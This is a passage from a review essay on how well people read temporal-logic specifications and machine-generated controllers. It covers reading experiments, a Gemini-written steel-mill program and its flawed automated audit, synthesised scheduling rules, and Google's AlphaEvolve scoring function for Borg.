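A wrong answer in the flag game could come from misreading the formula or from failing to think of a losing plan. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied just the reading, using short LTL formulas about a panel of coloured lights. They collected possible misconceptions from 90 students on a logic course, then put the most revealing questions to 57 students from the next year's course and 29 researchers with experience of LTL. Finally, 11 more students explained their reasoning aloud while answering questions about a locomotive.

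The table shows four formulas that people often got wrong. The first three come from questions that tested reading. The fourth is an answer people wrote when they were asked to express the meaning in the last column.

| Formula | What it requires | What people took it to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Red U Green | Green comes on at some point, and Red is on until then | Green may never come on, or Red must go off when Green comes on |
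| Red -> X X X Red | If Red is on at the first step, it is on three steps later | The same rule applies at every step |
| G (Red -> (X not Red and X X Red)) | Whenever Red is on, it is off at the next step and on again at the one after | Red blinks forever, although it may never come on at all |
| F (Red and X G not Red) | At some step Red is on, and it stays off after that | Red is on at exactly one step |

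About half of the 57 students believed that "until" allows the second event never to happen. Some researchers also misread the second formula. Each researcher saw three of the five reading questions, so about 17 would have seen this one, and four answers added an "always" that the formula does not contain. The fourth formula is wrong because Red may go on and off several times before it finally stays off. Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

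Writing formulas was harder than reading them.

| Group | Wrong when putting LTL into English | Wrong when putting English into LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

These rates probably overstate how often people misread an average formula, because Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had already exposed misconceptions. But the formulas were much shorter than most real specifications.

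Another error came from an English keyword. The students used Electrum, a language that writes X as `after`. In English, "after" joins two events, so some students wrote `Red after (not Red)`. In Electrum, `after (not Red)` means "Red is off at the next step" and the space before it means "and", so the formula is legal but doesn't have its English meaning. Greenman and colleagues renamed the operator `next_state` in their later materials, and the board that oversees the related language Alloy agreed that a space should no longer mean "and".

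Siu and colleagues reanalysed the questions in which Greenman's participants judged whether a sequence of states satisfied a formula. People did better on these questions than in the flag game, since they had only one sequence to check and two possible answers. But they again had more trouble with sequences that broke the formula than with those that satisfied it, although this difference was clearer in some groups than in others.

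### Making people show their work

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), by another team at Lincoln Laboratory, tested whether people would do better if they had to construct examples. It used the simpler game described above, with a goal to reach in 30 steps and guards to avoid. Each of 55 participants judged ten specifications as valid or invalid and received $15 plus $2 per right answer.

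A control group only gave answers, while the other two groups had to support theirs with plans drawn on the grid. They had to draw three winning plans that met the specification to answer "valid", or one losing plan that met it to answer "invalid". In one of these two groups, software rejected any plan that broke the specification.

The control group got 62% right, the group that drew plans without feedback 66%, and the group that drew them with feedback 67%. These differences were not significant, although drawing plans roughly doubled the time people took, from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40. The figures leave out four people who took part only to think aloud and eight who gave up. The overall average of 65% was better than the 50% expected from guessing, but it does not show progress since the first study, because that study used a different game and offered three possible answers.

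The plans people drew help to explain their errors. Without feedback, 34% of the plans broke the specification they were supposed to illustrate. When the specification was invalid, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with plans that met it. An invalid specification may still allow many winning plans, so a person can understand the notation, draw three winning plans and wrongly conclude that there are no losing ones. Practice in producing examples may have drawn people's attention away from the exceptions.

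One participant described a better approach: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." If the robot could not get itself caught, the participant checked whether it could fail to reach the goal in time. This approach treats the specification as a contract with an opponent who will exploit any gap, much as synthesis methods treat the environment. Hurley and colleagues suggest that training people to look for such gaps might help, and that lawyers or compliance officers might be better at it than logicians.

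The specifications in this study were longer, with 43 to 97 symbols and a nesting depth of 3 to 5. Complexity again did not significantly predict errors, but four participants said the nesting gave them trouble. With only ten judgements per person, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### Translations, examples and games

Language models can now translate between English and temporal logic, so people might not have to read the notation. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) used language models to turn written requirements into LTL and explain each formula in a paragraph or two. The paper calls these explanations helpful for difficult formulas but says they may not be enough for a developer without formal training. It recommends also using ltl2timeline, a tool that draws a formula as a timeline.

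An English translation can also preserve the ambiguity that caused the trouble. "Red is on until Green is on" is a faithful translation of Red U Green, but a reader who thinks the formula allows Green never to come on will read the English the same way. A good explanation would have to state the disputed consequences, which are that Green must come on and that Red may stay on afterwards.

*Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Choi, Pant and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical check. A language model translates an operator's command into STL, and a filter calculates whether the vehicle can carry out each part. If a part is impossible, the model reports which one to the operator. In one test with an impossible mission, GPT-4o classified the mission as feasible and two other models gave inconclusive answers, while the filter correctly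 rejected all three translations. The filter can miss conflicts between parts that are each feasible separately. It also checks only what the vehicle can do, so it would pass a feasible formula that misstates what the operator wanted.

People can also judge behaviour instead of formulas. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the user labels example runs as acceptable or not and answers questions in ordinary language when able to. Each label eliminates every candidate formula that disagrees with it, so a wrong label could eliminate the right formula. If each label halved the number of remaining candidates, 20 labels would be enough to pick one formula out of a million.

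Hurley and colleagues propose that software should look for revealing examples and show them to the reader. STL makes this possible because it can measure the margin by which a plan meets a specification, called its robustness. For "gap > 1", the robustness at one step is the gap minus 1, and for "always" it is the lowest value over the period. A plan whose smallest gap is 1.2 has a robustness of 0.2, so the software would show it before a plan that stays four spaces away. However, this would not reliably expose a missing requirement. With the faulty specification G[0,15] (gap > 1), a collision at step 20 does not lower the robustness, because the formula covers only steps 0 to 15.

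In *Tempus fugit*, Bisping, Loch and colleagues (2026) describe a browser game meant to teach people the notation. They consider the core concepts easy to grasp and attribute the difficulty of reading formulas to unfamiliar notation and people's beliefs about their own ability. The player's spells work only when a temporal logic formula is true, so players have to learn to read formulas to win. The paper covers the game's design and reports no measurements of what players learn. The results for the English format suggest that familiarity with the notation would solve only part of the problem.

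### Experts and their tools as the intended readers

Defenders of temporal logic can reply that it was never meant for the general public. Engineers write it for other trained engineers, who use software to check what a formula implies. X-rays, too, are useful even though people without medical training cannot read them reliably.

The experiments support part of this reply. Familiarity with formal methods significantly improved scores in the flag game, and the researchers in Greenman's study made fewer mistakes than the students. Siu and colleagues also summarise older studies of Z, another formal specification language, including experiments by Rick Vinter and colleagues in which years of experience predicted correct interpretation better than the type of training did.

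But the advantage was modest. In the flag game, familiarity had a correlation of 0.28 with score, so it accounted for only about 8% of the variation in people's rankings. The 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar were highly confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong. Their mix of answers did not differ significantly from everyone else's, so there is no sign that expertise corrected the tendency to approve. Vinter's trained computer scientists also relied on habits from everyday language. In the second Lincoln Laboratory study, familiarity made no significant difference, but only seven participants rated theirs above the middle of the scale.

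The researchers' 15% error rate on short formulas matters because a specification usually combines many formulas, and one misreading can be enough to approve the wrong behaviour. If a researcher misread each formula independently at that rate, the chance of reading ten correctly would be about 20%. Greenman and colleagues began their study after watching a roboticist make a mistake while introducing LTL at a research talk. Neither the speaker nor the audience, which had some knowledge of LTL, noticed the mistake.

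None of these experiments gave experts both a full set of tools and a system they knew well, so they do not refute the claim that experts manage in practice. Siu and colleagues point out that formal methods experts seldom check specifications by hand. A model checker, which tests a system against a formula, could have solved the flag game if someone had written the rules for winning as a second formula. The experimenters used a game with exact rules so they could mark the answers, but meant it to stand for intentions that are harder to formalise, such as watching out for cyclists.

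Tools also fail to detect some misreadings. Suppose an engineer wants a warning light to come on exactly once and writes the fourth formula in the table above. A synthesiser may then produce a controller that flashes the light three times before leaving it off. If the engineer runs a model checker on the controller with the same formula, the controller will pass.

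## Case reports of generated controllers being inspected, edited and deployed

Advocates of synthesised programs say that people can correct faults in them by hand, but participants in the reading experiments with Karel and MicroRTS programs were not asked to change any. Most of the evidence on editing comes from case reports, in which a research group or company describes a controller it generated, what people noticed in the code, and sometimes whether it was deployed.

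### A controller for rolling steel

In a hot rolling mill, a heated slab of steel passes between rollers several times until it is thin enough. For each pass, an operator chooses how many millimetres thinner to make the slab, how long to wait and how fast to roll. These choices also affect the temperature of the steel and the size of its crystal grains. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro write Python programs that make these choices. The programs ran only in a physics simulator.

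The best program came from one of 52 separate searches. It averaged 55.5 points over eight scenarios, compared with 41.0 for three simple rules that the researchers wrote by hand. In plain words, the version they print is:

```
if the mill can remove everything that is left in one pass:
    remove it, wait 1 second, roll at speed setting 3
otherwise:
    REDUCTION
    if less is left than the mill can remove in one pass:
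        remove half of it
    otherwise:
        remove thickness × (1 - e^-s), where s is
            0.8 if the grains are more than twice the target size
            0.4 if they are above the target size
            0.1 if they are at or below it
    WAIT
    1 second if the steel is at most 25 degrees too hot
    otherwise 5 to 40 seconds, rising with the excess heat
    SPEED
    setting 2 if the rolling force is above 70% of the limit
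    setting 6 if it is below 25%, otherwise setting 5
```

Siboni and colleagues describe this as three layers of metallurgical reasoning, one each for thickness, temperature and force. For example, a slab might have to be reduced from 100 mm to 10 mm thick, and its grains from 200 micrometres to 12. The mill can remove at most 30 mm per pass, so it cannot finish in one pass. The grains are far too large, so s is 0.8 and the formula gives 55 mm, which the mill's limit reduces to 30. The steel is 200 degrees too hot, so the wait is 40 seconds. The mill has not yet measured any force, so the speed setting is 6. A reader can work all of this out without a calculator, except for one exponential.

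Reading the program also exposed a branch that can never run. The branch would remove half of what is left, but only if the mill could remove all of it, and in that case the program has already done so at the top. A comment in the code labels this branch "conservative", so someone who wanted gentler final passes would probably change the half to a third, which would have no effect.

Over 81 test cases, the program exceeded the mill's force limit twice and its torque limit 11 times, while the hand-written rules exceeded the two limits four times in total. A likely cause is visible in the printed code, which checks the force but not the torque. An engineer could add a torque check, but would have to run the simulator to find out how it affects the steel.

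Siboni and colleagues say that an expert can check each decision against metallurgical principles and change thresholds before deployment. The claim is plausible for a program this short, but they did not test it with an expert in their experiments.

### Auditing 174 programs

One search produces dozens of candidate programs, and Siboni and colleagues concede that people cannot inspect them all. They built an automated audit that takes a median of 0.05 seconds per program and has five parts:

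1. It checks the code without running it, for example for forbidden imports and for divisions that could have a zero below the line.
2. It follows the range of each input through the arithmetic. If the thickness is between 5 and 110 mm and the target between 5 and 15 mm, the difference must lie between −10 and 105 mm.
3. It applies 11 formal requirements, such as never rolling the slab thinner than its target.
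4. It uses the solver Z3 to try to prove those requirements for every allowed input.
5. It runs the program on 207 test inputs to check the requirements that Z3 could not settle.

Z3 proved that all 174 programs the team audited meet three safety requirements. They never make the slab too thin, exceed the mill's limit per pass or choose a negative reduction. However, the simulator gives each program a list of permitted reductions that already excludes any that would break these requirements. The proofs only show that everything on the list is safe, so a neural network restricted to the same list would have the same guarantees.

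The tests of responsiveness are more useful to an engineer. On the test inputs, 92 of the 174 programs never changed the rolling speed in response to force or temperature. The search had therefore failed to produce a working response for one of the mill's three controls in most programs. Without the tests, a person would have had to read all the programs to find this out.

The audit also had faults. When Z3's translator could not handle a piece of code, it sometimes kept an outdated value, which was then used in the proof. The audit therefore "proved" for 63 programs, including the best one, that a thicker slab never gets a smaller reduction. In fact, with a target of 5 mm, the best program takes 2.0 mm off a slab of 7.00 mm and only 0.7 mm off one of 7.05 mm. Another check compared a formula with itself, so every program passed. After the team corrected it, Z3 could prove that requirement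 for only 98 programs. Even after the corrections, the 207 test inputs did not reveal the best program's violation.

The most serious fault in the best program violated none of the 11 requirements. In 5 of 42 scenarios outside the range used in the search, the program never finished the job. In one of them, the slab was at 5.400015 mm and had to reach 2 mm. Permitted reductions come in steps of 0.1 mm, so the largest available was 3.4 mm, just short of the 3.400015 mm needed. The program therefore skipped its finishing pass and used the formula with s = 0.1, which gave a reduction of about 0.5 mm. The simulator ignores any reduction below 1 mm, so the slab did not change, and the program repeated the same pass until it had used all 25 permitted passes.

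With s = 0.1, the formula removes about 9.5% of the thickness, which is less than 1 mm for any slab thinner than about 10.5 mm. A careful reader could work this out from the code, but would see the danger only if they also knew that the simulator ignores small passes, which is not stated in the program. Siboni and colleagues found this gap in their requirements by simulation, after the proofs had succeeded. They propose a twelfth requirement, that the program must remove at least 1 mm whenever at least 1 mm remains and the mill can remove that much.

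Their remedy is to keep a few complementary programs, simulate all of them on each new job and use the best result. One set of four from the same search finished 41 of the 42 scenarios, and another set of four, from a different group of searches, finished all of them. But an engineer who wants to approve the controller must then read four programs instead of one. Higher-scoring programs also tended to be longer and to set off slightly more warnings, so choosing by score tends to give the engineer more to read.

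### A rule for scheduling a workshop

The steel program mostly compares one quantity at a time with a threshold. *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) synthesises programs whose tests combine five quantities, which makes the programs harder to edit. They schedule a job shop, where each job must visit several machines in a fixed order and each machine handles one operation at a time. The aim is to finish the last job as early as possible.

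Factories often use simple dispatching rules for this, such as starting the job with the shortest next operation. At each step, a program from Hu and colleagues picks one of five such rules. They tested the programs on published benchmark problems, not in a factory. The program they print is:

```
if 1.00 + 0.79 LD - 0.84 AM + 1.20 AO - 0.84 JD - 1.84 ST > 0:
    start the job with the most work remaining
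else if -1.11 - 0.24 LD + 1.66 AM + 1.35 AO - 1.98 JD + 1.46 ST > 0:
    start the job with the fewest operations remaining
otherwise:
    start the job with the shortest next operation
```

AM is the share of machines that are free, and AO is the share of operations that are ready to start. The other three measure unevenness as the difference between the largest and smallest values, divided by the largest. LD applies this formula to machine loads, JD to the time each job still needs, and ST to the lengths of the remaining operations.

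Suppose a workshop has 20 jobs and 10 machines, and each job visits every machine once, for a total of 200 operations. Four machines are free and ten operations are ready. The table works through one decision with these and three other invented values.

| Feature | Value | "Most work" test | "Fewest operations" test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | 1.000 | −1.110 |
| LD | 0.50 | 0.395 | −0.120 |
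| AM | 0.40 | −0.336 | 0.664 |
| AO | 0.05 | 0.060 | 0.068 |
| JD | 0.40 | −0.336 | −0.792 |
| ST | 0.80 | −1.472 | 1.168 |
| Total | | −0.689 | −0.122 |

Both totals are negative, so the program starts the job with the shortest next operation. The ten multiplications are tedious, but they show a planner exactly why the program did not choose differently. If one more machine had been free, AM would have been 0.50, the last total would have risen by 0.166 to about 0.044, and the program would have started the job with the fewest operations remaining.

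A planner can also calculate how a new weight affects this decision. Changing the weight of ST in the "most work" test from −1.84 to −0.90 adds 0.94 × 0.80 = 0.752 to the total, which becomes positive. Since ST is never negative, this edit can only move decisions towards the most-work rule. However, only a simulation can show the effect on the final result, as with edits to the racing program, because the schedule requires 200 such decisions and one early switch can reorder everything that follows. Simulation is at least quick here, since Hu and colleagues' searches ran 10,000 simulated schedules in about 22 minutes on average.

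A feature's weight is also a poor guide to its importance. AO has a weight of 1.20 in the "most work" test, and Hu and colleagues partly attribute the choice of that rule to a high AO. But each of the 20 jobs can have only one operation ready at a time, so if the ratio counts all 200 operations, AO cannot exceed 0.1. It then adds at most 0.12 to the total, while ST can subtract up to 1.84.

Names can also mislead. Hu and colleagues call LD "machine load balance", although it is zero when the loads are balanced. ChatGPT-4.1's summary of the program, which they requested, gives "resources are balanced" as a reason for choosing the most-work rule. If "resources" means the machines, this is backwards, because uneven loads raise the total that favours this rule. Hu and colleagues suggest checking such explanations against the signs of the weights.

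The programs produced shorter schedules than a neural network that chose among the same five rules. On problems with 100 jobs and 20 machines, their schedules were 1.02% longer than the best known ones, compared with 7.06% for the network. On problems with 20 jobs and 15 machines, the figures were 11.42% and 18.38%. Some networks that build the schedule directly did better than the programs on the smaller problems, and one came within 8.8% of the best known schedules.

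However, Hu and colleagues ran a separate search for each benchmark problem. A factory that did the same would get a new program, with new weights, for each new set of jobs, and its planners would have to learn to read each one. Hu and colleagues limited the programs to a depth of four because large programs are hard for people to understand, but a path with four tests still contains 24 weights. They leave studies with human readers to future work.

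### Google's data-centre scheduler

Google has used a generated program in production. Its scheduler, Borg, assigns jobs to machines across the company's data centres. A machine can run out of processor capacity while it still has free memory, or the reverse, and the leftover then goes to waste. An early version of AlphaEvolve, the program search mentioned earlier, started from the function that Google already used to rank machines for a job and produced this one:

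score = −(p + m + m/p + p/m),

where p is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job needs, and m is the share of its free memory. Borg prefers machines with higher scores, though it also considers other goals. The last two terms add up to 2 when p and m are equal and to more when they differ, so the function favours machines whose free resources match the proportions of the job.

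Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 4 GB of memory. A machine with 4 cores and 8 GB free scores −3.0, because p and m are both 0.5. A machine with 4 cores and 40 GB free scores −5.8, because the job would use half the free cores and leave most of the memory stranded. A machine with 20 cores and 40 GB free scores −2.2, the best of the three. The function is one line of arithmetic with no branches or fitted constants, so a reader can see that it penalises mismatched proportions and, among machines with the right proportions, scores emptier ones higher.

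According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the function had been in production for over a year and continuously recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google developed the function on a simulator that replayed past workloads, then tested it on recent workloads that the search had not used. Measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulation.

Google DeepMind lists four operational advantages of human-readable code: interpretability, debuggability, predictability and ease of deployment. Google says it chose this code over deep reinforcement learning for these advantages and because the code performed better. It does not report the deep reinforcement learning results, so outsiders cannot tell how much readability influenced the choice. It also does not describe an engineer finding a bug in the code or editing it.

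Google's engineers also did not have to rely on reading alone to keep the function safe, because Borg applies the score only to machines it has already found able to run the job. A bad formula could waste capacity, but it could not put a job on a machine without room for it. The list of permitted reductions protects the simulated steel mill in a similar way.

Later reports add little about the scheduler. Google Cloud repeated the 0.7% figure in December 2025. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026), gives no new figure for scheduling but describes other uses. For example, improved rules for reorganising stored data in Google's Spanner database cut the extra data written by 20%.

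Google does not require readable code throughout its scheduling. Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles* describes another addition to Borg, in which a prediction model estimates how long each virtual machine will keep running. A scoring function then favours hosts whose virtual machines should all finish at about the same time. In one example, the model expects a new virtual machine to run for 0.2 days, but if it is still running after a day, the model expects it to run for four more days. An engineer can read the scoring function to see how it uses these estimates, but not to find out why the model made them.

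### Decision trees copied from neural schedulers

*Interpretable Modeling of Deep Reinforcement Learning Driven Scheduling* (2024) tries to make a neural job scheduler for a computing cluster readable after training. Like VIPER, it trains a decision tree to imitate the neural network, but it also shows how the tree can help designers choose the network's reward. The tree serves as a diagnostic tool, and readers make their corrections in the network's training.

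Suppose, for example, that the tree shows that the scheduler almost always passes over large jobs. An engineer could change the test responsible, leaving the other branches as they were, or raise the reward for finishing large jobs and retrain the network. Retraining lets the network adjust its other decisions to the new goal, but it can change any branch of the next tree, so the engineer would have to reread the whole tree to find out what else changed.

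*Learning Interpretable Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (2024) also trains readable models on the decisions of a reinforcement learning scheduler. It reports a significant gap between reinforcement learning schedulers and practical use. Google's scoring function faced a smaller gap because it replaced an existing function of the same kind and engineers could leave the rest of Borg unchanged.

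### Who reports and who reads

*Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) presents 16 organisations that have used the product, all of them positive about it. The only failures mentioned are those of older methods. BASF, for example, says that its earlier attempts to model its supply network with deterministic models all failed. Companies have little reason to publish failures, so the page would look the same whether 20 or 400 organisations had tried the product, and we cannot tell from it how often the search produces something worth using.

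Such accounts also omit how much work the reading takes. A director at the software company JetBrains says, "Engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision." He does not say how long a review takes, how many generated programs his engineers reject, or what faults they find. Those details would show whether the engineers catch real problems or merely approve whatever scores well.

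Research papers report failures more openly, as Siboni and colleagues did with the stalled slab and the false proofs. But the people who read the programs in these papers are usually the ones who built the system. Bosio and Mueller edited their own ball-in-cup program, and Bastani and colleagues repaired their own Pong tree. Siboni and colleagues knew that their simulator ignores passes below 1 mm, which explains the stall. A mill engineer who took over the program later would have only the code and its comments, one of which describes a branch that never runs.

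Researchers can avoid this problem by giving the program to people who did not build it. Rohan Paleja and colleagues have studied people who edit a tree-shaped policy while working with the agent it controls, using team performance as a measure of success. Researchers could test the steel program in a similar way by giving mill engineers the code and the case of the stalled slab, then recording how many find the cause and whether their corrections make the program fail on other slabs.
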